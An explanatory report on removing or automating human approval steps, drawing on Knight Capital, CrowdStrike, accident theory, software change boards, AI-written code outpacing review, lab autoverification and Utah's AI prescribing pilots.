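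Senior staff saw a large position building up as the market opened, so detection took very little of the 45 minutes. But their monitoring screen did not show the limits that applied, lagged when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. Staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so technicians tried to repair it while it was trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

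Staff in that position should disconnect first if

chance that the problem is real × loss per minute × minutes needed to find out > cost of a needless stop

Even if they had seen only a 10% chance of a serious error and needed 20 minutes to investigate, carrying on would have had an expected cost of about $20 million. A needless 20-minute stop would probably have cost Knight much less in lost business.

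An automatic stop would have been faster still. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any control. At its average pace, the router exceeded that limit in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

The SEC concluded that a simple double check of the installation could have averted the event. A program can compare the files on eight servers in seconds, so the check did not need human judgement. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC press release, 2013).

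### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, had an automated check, but it approved a faulty update. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 109,000 for each of the 78 minutes it was available.

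CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a definitions file that allowed this type of update to use 21 pieces of information, although the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the mismatch did no harm. The new update required a particular value, and computers crashed when the software looked for it.

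The program that approved updates, the Content Validator, checked them against the same file of definitions, so it also expected 21 and repeated the engineers' mistake. Citibank's three approvers had likewise all made the same mistake. Loading the update on a few Windows computers would probably have exposed the engineers' mistake. CrowdStrike skipped that test partly because it trusted the validator and partly because four similar updates had caused no trouble.

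Holding the update for a day would not have helped on its own, because the file was harmless until a computer loaded it. Knight's staff, by contrast, had warnings in their inboxes while they waited for the market to open.

heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* notes that withdrawing the update did not help computers already stuck in a cycle of restarting. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the affected software to be back online. In a case like this, the loss per minute has to include the days of repair that each extra minute causes.

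CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports that CrowdStrike released such updates 10 to 12 times a day and used to send each one to all customers at once. It now tests every update in the software that will run it and releases it to a small group of computers first. If that group had been 1% of the devices affected in July, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can now choose when to accept updates, and that the software can detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode.

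These changes can be made without a committee approving each update, but they slow some updates down. Customers who receive an update last stay exposed for longer to the attacks it is meant to detect.

### Tight coupling

Perrow, the sociologist who disagreed with Vaughan about Challenger, developed a theory of why some systems leave so little time to intervene. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, contrasts two kinds of system:

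| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Work can wait | Work cannot wait |
| Order of steps | Staff can change it | Fixed |
| Ways to reach the goal | Several | One |
| Spare staff and supplies | Some | Few |
| Buffers | May exist by chance | Only those that designers built in |

The last row shows how automation can make a process less safe without anyone deciding that it should. Paper processes have accidental buffers, such as a form that sits in a tray over the weekend, and these disappear when the process is automated unless somebody thinks to specify them in the program.

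Perrow considered tight coupling most dangerous in complex systems, where small failures can combine unexpectedly. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex, but it can replace an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision, so it is loosely coupled. He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually, if rarely, have a serious accident, which he called a "normal accident".

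Knight Capital's loss resembles what Perrow calls a normal accident, because the old code, the moved counter, the reused setting and the missed server did little harm until they combined. But in Perrow's model case, nobody did anything seriously wrong, whereas Knight had neither a second check nor a plan for stopping.

The theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators followed their training and made the accident worse. About two hours later, someone who had just arrived understood what was happening, which saved the rest of the core from melting. Knight lost its money in less than half that time, so a newcomer there might have arrived too late.

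In some work, the approval step is the last easy point to stop. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of Perrow's book, describes tightly coupled processes as ones that people must finish within a certain time once they start. A surgical team can easily postpone an operation before the first cut but can't take a day to reconsider halfway through.

### Where the saved time goes

An organisation that automates its approvals probably won't keep the time it saves as a safety margin. Rasmussen (1997) explains why in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. He pictured daily work as movement within three boundaries: financial failure, an unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers steer away from the first and workers from the second, so both tend to drift towards the third.

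Suppose a company automates payment approval, cutting the time from two days to a minute. At first, the company has two spare days to catch mistakes. Then the finance department promises suppliers faster payment, other departments send it more work, and a manager cuts the staff who answer suppliers' questions. Each decision saves money and nothing visibly goes wrong. But if twice as many payments go out and mistakes take twice as long to notice, a repeating error costs four times as much. The Australian government followed this pattern with Robodebt, using the time saved on each review to send far more notices.

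Several safeguards can hide the drift, because nothing happens when one fails. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for its design, the harbours, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each tried to work efficiently, but none could see how much of the ship's safety margin the others had already used.

Rasmussen relied largely on accident investigations, which leave out organisations that faced the same pressures and had no accident. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a simulation, which makes his explanation more plausible but can't show how often real organisations drift.

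He also doubted that simply adding margin would help, because people tend to use it up. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it. He thought working close to a known boundary could be safer than relying on a large margin that shrinks unpredictably. By that reasoning, a company might be better off replacing an accidental two-day delay with a deliberate four-hour hold on payments to new accounts, and showing staff how long they have left to cancel each payment.

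### How aircraft carriers catch mistakes

In the 1980s, a group of researchers studied organisations that seemed to do dangerous, fast-moving work with very few serious failures. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what they saw on two US Navy aircraft carriers. The crews were young and half the officers changed every year, yet they landed jets on a short, moving runway.

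On an aircraft carrier, cables stop each landing aircraft, and the crew must set the cables' four engines to suit its weight and speed. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear off the aircraft's hook, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll into the sea. Separate teams set the engines, people in two other places repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people may be listening. By April 1987, the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings and recorded no aircraft lost to a wrong setting.

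Anyone on the flight deck who sees a danger, whatever their rank, must halt operations without asking permission. Superiors may question the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a false alarm, and they often praise a correct one in public. Officers from different units settle most of the next day's flight plan by argument and negotiation, and a direct order is used only when they can't agree.

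The ships also keep spare capacity. Some units normally work below their limit so they can take over if another fails, and most officers can do several jobs. When one carrier cut its preparation by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to crew and equipment rise.

The group also studied air traffic controllers, who build slack into the distance between aircraft. If two aircraft are five miles apart and the one behind is gaining at 60 miles an hour, controllers have five minutes to correct a mistake.

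The management researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew five principles from work like this. Organisations should look for small failures and near misses, distrust simple explanations, stay aware of what is happening on the front line, prepare to recover from errors, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

Knight had already had a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send wrong orders.

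### What automation removes and what it can keep

Automated approval makes some of these practices harder and others easier:

| Practice | What automation may remove | What the organisation can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping checks | Colleagues who see a request in passing | A second check that uses different information |
| Anyone can halt work | People who are watching when an action happens | A stop button for all staff, plus automatic limits |
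| Whoever knows most decides | The chance to ask around | A named expert for each kind of exception |
| Attention to near misses | The clerk who remembers an odd case | A complete log that somebody has time to read |
| Spare capacity | The staff whose pay it saves | Enough people to investigate a stop and do urgent work by hand |

Software could improve on the old process most by tracking near misses, because it can record every payment that someone cancelled or corrected. But these records help only if someone reads them, which did not happen with Knight's 97 emails.

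An organisation should let many people stop a program but only a few change or restart it. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that junior sailors can make a decision about a landing in only one direction, which is to abort it. They warn that in a complex, tightly coupled system, people who act alone may cause an accident because they can't see how their decision affects everyone else's. Knight's technicians acted alone in this way when they changed the seven working servers.

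Stopping must also be safe. If an agency halts its benefit payments, some people may be unable to pay their rent. It could instead pay everyone the previous month's amount while staff investigate.

### Good practice or just more slack?

It is hard to tell whether the carriers were safe because of these practices or because they had time to spare. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) report in *Reconciliation can lead to better application* that Perrow still considered normal accidents inevitable, even in organisations that followed high-reliability practices.

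Dulac and colleagues argue that the organisations in the original research were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft well apart. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert flights, or cancel them in bad weather. If so, these organisations' success supports Perrow's view that loose coupling makes systems safer.

Safety was also the main goal or close to it for these organisations, but most organisations have to balance it against other goals. NASA, for example, flew the space shuttle with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems in its critical components, because it could not wait until it understood everything.

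Dulac and colleagues also criticise Perrow, saying he was too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, adding backups, which makes a system more complex. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling.

The evidence that aircraft carriers are highly reliable is weaker than their reputation suggests. One test of a high-reliability organisation is whether it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any dangerous organisation still operating would pass this test. They add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

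The *Enterprise* had no losses from cable-setting errors in 250,000 landings, but the true rate could still be as high as one in about 83,000. For the whole fleet, Rochlin and colleagues relied on experienced crew members, who thought there had been six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years.

The original studies also looked at parts of organisations, and *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the subject, says these parts did not necessarily represent the whole. *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe*, by a practitioner who worked with carriers' propulsion plants, notes that the research left those plants out. It also asks whether five principles are too many, too few or too general. Without a comparison with less successful ships, nobody can say which practices explain the carriers' success.

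Perrow's theory is also hard to test. It predicts rare accidents but gives no rate, so a long safe period doesn't disprove it. The encyclopedia entry classes Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as avoidable mistakes instead of normal accidents. Sagan compared the two theories using near misses with US nuclear weapons and favoured Perrow's.

Neither side's evidence justifies removing all the slack from a process in the hope that well-trained staff will make up for it.

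### The cost of waiting

Waiting can also do serious harm. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of several cancers and found that each four-week delay to surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death. Jones and colleagues (2022) examined more than five million patients admitted through English emergency departments and estimated one extra death for every 82 who waited six to eight hours for a bed. Both findings come from observational data, so other differences between patients may explain part of them. An approval step that adds to such delays can add to the harm, though neither delay was purely a wait for approval.

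A deliberate wait is worthwhile when

chance that the request is harmful × chance that the problem comes to light during the wait × loss avoided > cost of the wait

Suppose 2% of £50,000 payments to new accounts are fraudulent, and a one-day hold would expose a tenth of those frauds. The hold is then worth £100 per payment on average. That is far more than a day's interest, which is about £7 at 5% a year, but less than the £1,000 lost if the delay forfeits a 2% discount for prompt payment.

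#### Checking time and queueing time

Most of a long wait for approval may be time in which nobody is looking at the request. If requests arrive at random and the time needed to check them varies a good deal, a standard formula for a single approver is

average total time = average checking time / (1 − share of time the approver is busy)

For a check that takes 10 minutes on average, this gives:

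| Share of time busy | Average total time | Time in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 200 minutes | 190 minutes |

Reducing an approver's workload from 90% to 80% of capacity halves the delay without shortening any check. Spare capacity can therefore make a process both faster and safer.

A program that decides the easy half of the requests can help even more. An approver who was busy 90% of the time is then busy 45% of the time, and the average total time falls to about 18 minutes. But if the remaining requests are harder and take 20 minutes each, the approver is as busy as before and the average rises to 200 minutes.

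Queues sometimes protect people by chance, but they delay sound requests as much as doubtful ones, and the wait is longest when approvers are busiest. An organisation that wants this protection can hold only the requests for which later information is likely to matter, such as payments to new accounts.

### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which let trading run at full speed until prices move too far and then pause it. US exchanges adopted them after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, unless it is near the end of the day. Trading stops again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day if it reaches 20%.

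Even a short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic control stopped trading in a major share-index future for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. But many individual shares kept falling because the pause did not cover them.

A badly designed circuit breaker may make a panic worse. On 4 January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market that day and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Investors may have rushed to sell before the next halt. The authorities suspended the breaker after four days.

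An organisation can put a similar limit on an approval program, but it has to choose what to measure. Knight's router had a control on the price of orders, but this did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the loss. A control that compared the number of shares being sent out with the number customers had ordered would have caught the error almost at once.

A payments program could stop when an hour's total reaches twice the usual amount, or when unusually many payments go to new accounts. Somebody must then be available to find out why, and to restart the program if the cause is only a busy payday. These limits would miss the £50 overpayments in the earlier example. If the average invoice were £1,000, the overpayments would raise the hourly total by only 5%, so the company would need an audit sample or a supplier's phone call to discover them.

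## Replacing prior approval with tests, small changes and rollback

Instead of asking a change board for permission, many software teams now release a change to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong, which can limit the harm from a faulty change. These teams accept that some faulty changes will get through, which a board tries to prevent, and they try to make those changes small, easy to notice and quick to undo.

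### How the newer method works

Suppose an online shop wants to charge more for delivering heavy parcels. Under the old system, a developer would write the code, fill in a request and wait for the board's weekly meeting. The shop would then release all of that week's approved changes together. With the newer method, the change goes through five steps:

1. The developer makes the smallest change that works on its own, perhaps 40 lines of code.
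2. A program tests the change automatically. It might calculate the charge for several hundred sample orders and compare each result with the right answer. A wrong result blocks the change.
3. A colleague reads the code, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. This is called peer review.
4. The shop releases the change to 1% of its customers and monitors errors and sales.
5. If everything looks normal, more customers receive the change. If not, the shop restores the previous version, which is called a rollback.

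Each job of the old approval step then has a replacement, though none is a perfect match:

| Job of the change board | Replacement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Screening out faulty changes | Automated tests and peer review | Nobody wrote a test for the fault |
| Supplying missing facts | A reviewer who knows the code, and monitoring after release | The change clashes with another team's work |
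| Deterring careless work | Knowing that a colleague will read the code | Colleagues approve without reading |
| Leaving time to notice problems | Gradual release | The fault appears only at the end of the month |
| Power to refuse | The reviewer before release, rollback afterwards | Nobody can undo the effects |
| Record of responsibility | A log of who wrote and approved the change | The log doesn't show how carefully anyone read it |

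Peer review also preserves separation of duties, since someone other than the author still has to approve the change. DORA recommends recording that approval in the tools developers already use, so that auditors can find it.

Small changes help mainly because they make faults easier to find. If 2% of changes are faulty, a release that combines 50 changes has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of containing at least one fault. If it does, staff have to work out which of the 50 caused the trouble, or whether two caused it together. Releasing the changes one at a time produces the same number of faulty changes on average, but staff usually know which one to undo.

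Gradual release limits how many people a fault affects. Suppose the new delivery charge is wrong and would cost the shop £1,000 a minute if it applied to all customers. If staff need 30 minutes to notice and 5 to roll back, releasing it to everyone costs £35,000 and releasing it to 1% costs £350. But a rare fault can take much longer to show up in a small group. If the fault affects one order in 10,000 and the first group places 200 orders an hour, an hour's trial has only a 2% chance of including an affected order.

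Rollback works only if restoring the old version also undoes the new version's effects. It can correct a wrong delivery charge, but it can't retrieve leaked customer records, and it didn't fix the computers that CrowdStrike's update had already crashed.

### What boards add

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* found, from survey data, that requiring an outside board or a senior manager to approve changes was associated with worse software delivery, and in particular slower delivery. It found no evidence that a more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

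DORA's explanation is that waiting for approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which fail more often. If managers respond by adding approvals, the batches grow again. Members of the approval board may also be too far from the work to understand what a change will do.

This is a correlation from a survey, so it doesn't show what would happen if a particular company abolished its board. A bank with old, fragile systems may have a stricter board because it has more failures. The board could be preventing many failures, and the bank could still have more of them than a young company with modern systems and no board. DORA's measure is the share of releases that need urgent repair, so a misplaced button can count as much as a day-long payments outage.

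*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed data on more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some refused none all year. Nearly 68,000 major changes led to about 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8%, compared with 1.6% for changes of all types.

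Given these figures, the FCA questioned how effective the boards were. The boards could still have been useful, since teams may have improved or dropped some changes because a board would see them. Major changes are also riskier to begin with, which people from the firms attributed to the changes' complexity and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts.

Suppose a board sees 1,000 major changes and refuses 100. If 38 of the 1,000 are faulty and the board refuses changes at random, 3.8% of those it approves will be faulty. If 134 are faulty and the board refuses only faulty ones, 34 of the 900 approved changes will be faulty, also 3.8%. The FCA's figures are therefore compatible both with boards that refuse changes at random and with boards that prevent three-quarters of all faults.

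Firms rush emergency changes through some of the usual checks, yet only about 1.5% of some 33,000 emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly less than the average for all changes. This may not mean that the usual checks do little. The FCA points out that staff may not have recorded a new incident when they already had one open for the same problem, and that people may take more care in an emergency.

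The FCA's evidence supports part of the newer method. Firms that released smaller changes more often had better results, and the regulator criticised heavy reliance on manual testing and review. But firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents than those with newer ones, and firms did better when they consulted a wide range of technical and business experts about a change. These are also correlations, but they are a reason not to treat all outside scrutiny as waste.

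The FCA suggested that many boards work more like "flight control" than quality control, making sure that changes don't collide. DORA would keep a board for much the same purpose, and also to help teams improve their methods and to settle business questions such as whether to launch early and accept more risk. The board would tell teams about one another's plans. Although the online shop might not need a board to check 40 lines of code, it would want somebody to notice that the warehouse team had scheduled a change to how it weighs parcels for the same day.

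### When there is too much code to review

The newer method depends on colleagues having time to read each other's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a medium-sized software firm where that became difficult. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

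The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of the changes, according to the company's own labels.

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines in the median change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

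AI may not account for the whole increase in output. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimate that AI use raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at the same time, so it could reflect better AI models or something unrelated to AI.

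The number of changes more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. This would be expected if reviewers were running out of time, although a reviewer may also approve a change without comment after reading it closely and finding nothing wrong.

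The amount of code that went unreviewed grew more than the percentages suggest, because the total number of changes also rose. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. If 11% went without human review at first and 32% did later, the number of unreviewed changes rose from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers commented on more changes than before, about 65 instead of 39, but the total grew faster.

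Review also became a bottleneck. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than similar changes by the same author. Delays across the company peaked in 2025 and then eased, mainly because more changes skipped detailed human review. Among changes that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

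#### Did quality suffer?

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After AI-written changes, the same developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. Developers seemed busier in general, with no clear sign that they were spending more of their effort on repairs.

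If the lost human reviews had been catching many serious faults, these measures would probably have worsened, so the company may have dropped a good deal of review that added delay but little safety. AI reviewers may also have caught some of the faults that people would have, though He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such reviewers. An AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code, as Kohli's language models shared errors on other tasks.

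He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are coarse. A fault counts only if somebody notices it and responds in a particular way. For example, the test of later fixes misses a mistake if a colleague repairs it instead of the code's author. At the level of AI use reached by April 2026, each developer submitted about 2.6 times as many bug fixes, but only 1.8 times as many changes overall. The extra fixes might have cleared up old problems or repaired new AI-written code, and the researchers could not tell which without the company's records of reported bugs.

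Rare, severe failures are even harder to detect. Suppose one change in 50,000 causes a disaster, and a company makes 100,000 changes a year. It would average two disasters a year. If weaker review doubled the risk, the company would still have about a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer the next year. The overall rate of reversals would stay steady because thousands of ordinary changes would outweigh the few disasters. A security hole that nobody discovers for two years wouldn't appear in the figures.

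Reversals and later fixes also don't measure what reviewers learn. Peer review spreads knowledge of the code as well as catching faults. If an AI writes a change and a colleague approves it without reading it, perhaps nobody understands it well. That may not matter until the change fails and the person on call has to work out what it does while the failure is still causing losses.

### Does wider evidence show the same?

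Studies of open-source projects, several of which He et al. summarise, give more cause for concern. One found that projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor produced code faster in the short term, but the code became more complex in the long term. Another found that AI agents' code was later altered more than other code. A third found that AI-assisted work left more maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. However, a controlled experiment found that developers had no more trouble building on code written with AI help than on code written without it.

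These results are compatible with the steady figures at He and colleagues' company. Complexity can build up for months before it causes a failure, while reversals and quick fixes reveal only faults that people find early. The open-source studies mostly compare AI-written code with other code, so they can't show how much of the difference better review would have removed.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 people, found that those who used AI more reported faster delivery but less stable software, meaning that more releases needed urgent repair or were themselves unplanned repairs. The previous year's survey had also linked AI use to more instability, but to slower delivery. DORA notes that these results are comparisons between people and that it doesn't want to give false assurance about causes.

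DORA tested whether instability matters less when a team can repair faults quickly, and found no sign that AI use made it less harmful. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. Working in small batches was associated with better product results for teams that used AI, although individual developers felt slightly less of a boost. Teams that often used rollback tended to perform better, but DORA says rollback does not directly reduce instability.

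Easy recovery might encourage teams to take more risks, much as Rasmussen expected people to use up a safety margin. In a correction to the same report, DORA describes a possible "form of risk compensation" among teams whose internal tools make recovery quick and easy. A team that can roll back in two minutes may decide that it needs fewer tests. That could be sensible for a change to a delivery charge, but terrible for a program that deletes old customer accounts, because rolling back the program may not restore them.

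A small rise in the failure rate can also hide a large rise in the number of failures. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about a newer DORA report, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% in DORA's model after a company adopts AI. If the company doubles its output from 1,000 changes to 2,000, failures rise from 50 to 120. The post also says that incidents per change rose by 242% while monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. Both could be true of one company only if its number of changes fell by about half, so the figures probably come from different groups or measures.

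Google Cloud (2025), DORA's parent organisation, attributes the instability to a growing volume of changes in companies that lack strong automated tests, good records of past versions and fast feedback. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to its own surge in changes by revising its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollback.

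### Amazon and the senior engineers

Another response is to bring back an approval step. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. The Financial Times then reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes this requirement as an addition to Amazon's existing code reviews.

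Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It also said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reports complicate the denial. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) says the Financial Times based its account on internal emails and briefings, which described a "trend of incidents" linked partly to AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the outages. CNBC reported that a senior vice president also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. A manager may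 have proposed the sign-off rule without the company adopting it, but the published accounts don't establish whether this happened.

Such a rule could help if the senior engineer knew something the junior one didn't, such as that the wiki was out of date. It would also take a lot of senior engineers' time. Suppose each senior engineer covers three colleagues who each submit 40 changes a month, and AI helps with 90% of them. Each senior engineer then has 108 extra changes to approve a month, which takes 27 hours at 15 minutes each. An engineer without those hours to spare will probably start approving changes unread.

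Amazon said its systems had let one team's mistake have a broader effect than it should have. That suggests limiting how far any one change can spread, rather than adding more human approval. Such a limit would contain a mistake whether it came from an AI tool, an old wiki or a tired senior engineer. If Amazon wanted more human approval as well, requiring it only for checkout and other critical systems would take far less of its engineers' time than reviewing every AI-assisted change.

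### Automatic release of laboratory results

Clinical laboratories have been automating a similar step for decades. A hospital laboratory may produce thousands of blood test results a day, and a technologist traditionally checked each one before it went to the doctor. Many laboratories now use autoverification, in which a program releases a result if it passes a set of rules.

For a potassium test, the program might ask:

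- Did the analyser report a fault?
- Did the latest quality-control samples, whose true values the laboratory knows, give the right answers?
- Is the result within the range that the machine can measure?
- Did blood cells burst in the tube, which would release potassium and raise the result?
- Is the result too different from the patient's last one?
- Does it make sense alongside the other results from the same tube?

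If the result passes every check, the program sends it to the doctor immediately. Otherwise it holds the result for a technologist, who may repeat the test or ask for a new blood sample. For example, a very high potassium level with a very low calcium level can mean that an additive from another tube has contaminated the sample. The program can check every sample for this pattern, at any hour.

*Autoverification in a Core Clinical Chemistry Laboratory at an Academic Medical Center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes how one American laboratory increased the share of results released without human review from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. The release rules also caught some rare errors by holding results in which a patient's albumin exceeded their total protein, which is impossible because albumin is one of the proteins in the total.

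The release rate doesn't show how many wrong results the rules let through. *Errors in a Stat Laboratory* (Carraro and Plebani, 2007) measured errors at an Italian hospital laboratory that handled urgent tests. Clinicians questioned 393 results from 51,746 analyses, and the laboratory confirmed 160 errors, or about 0.3% of analyses. About 62% of the errors arose before the analysis, for example when staff collected or labelled the sample. Another 15% arose during the analysis and 23% afterwards.

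These figures suggest why a technologist's final look may add little to good rules. Someone who sees only numbers on a screen can't tell that a nurse labelled the wrong tube unless the result differs noticeably from the patient's earlier ones, and a program can make that comparison every time. But the Italian study relied on clinicians to notice suspicious results, so it probably missed wrong results that looked plausible. Neither study measured whether having a program release results changes how many wrong ones reach doctors.

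Laboratories also have two advantages over software teams. They repeat the same tests, so they can refine a rule over thousands of similar cases, whereas every software change is different. They also run quality-control samples with known values, which work like the planted errors that can measure a human approver's catch rate. If an analyser drifts, these samples can reveal the problem before the program releases a whole morning's results.

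Medical laboratories cannot reverse the effects of a mistake as easily as an online shop can. A laboratory can send a corrected report within minutes of finding a mistake, but the doctor may already have treated the patient. A wrong potassium result can lead to dangerous treatment within the hour, so the laboratory has to put most of its effort into the rules that check results before release. The shop can use weaker checks because it can refund an incorrect delivery charge the next day.

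## Removing a human step in stages and keeping a way back

The American laboratory that released 99.5% of its results without human review took 13 years to reach that level. Few organisations will wait that long, but most can withdraw reviewers gradually and measure what they contribute before removing them completely.

### Running the program silently

In a silent parallel run, the program decides every request, but its decisions have no effect and the reviewers don't see them. The organisation then compares the two sets of decisions case by case. In the running example, with a program that catches 90% of harmful requests, refuses 2% of sound ones and errs independently of the reviewer, a month's comparison would look like this:

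| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 6 | 9,124 | 9,130 |
| Only the reviewer refuses | 14 | 480 | 494 |
| Only the program refuses | 54 | 186 | 240 |
| Both refuse | 126 | 10 | 136 |

At first, the organisation knows only the totals. Someone has to investigate to fill in the other columns. The 734 disagreements are the place to start because they show what the reviewer and the program each add.

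The overall agreement rate would be much less informative. This program agrees with the reviewer on 92.7% of requests, but a program that approved everything unread would agree on 93.7%, because the reviewer approves that share of requests.

The six harmful requests that both approved are much harder to find. Checking 500 of the 9,130 at random has about a 29% chance of finding at least one. Refusals are also hard to judge, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. The bank can investigate some refusals closely or, where the possible loss is small, approve a random few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see whether they repay.

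A silent run can't show how people will behave once the program's decision counts. The loan officers who retyped customers' debts until the rating passed would have had no reason to do so during one. The next stage therefore has to be live but limited. An organisation might decide a randomly chosen tenth of its requests by the program alone, then compare the losses on those requests with the losses on the rest.

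### Utah's two prescribing pilots

Utah law allows a state office to suspend certain rules while a company tests AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions for 192 common drugs. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label. The AI checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

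On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot that lets an AI issue a first prescription. Adults with acne answer questions and scan their faces, and the AI can prescribe a topical treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's plan for withdrawing its doctors.

| | Doctronic's refills | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
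| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Doctors then check | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Condition for moving on | The plan lists what to measure but sets no minimum figures | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state |

Accounts of Nolla's plan differ slightly. The company's medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, rather than ending at the 500th patient.

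#### What agreement with a doctor means

The agreement rate in Doctronic's first results depends heavily on how the company counts agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

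Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95% target on the 91% figure but meet it on the 97% figure. The 97% is more lenient because a second doctor checked only the recommendations that the first had not accepted. But the first doctor may have been too cautious, so the 91% could understate how often the AI was right.

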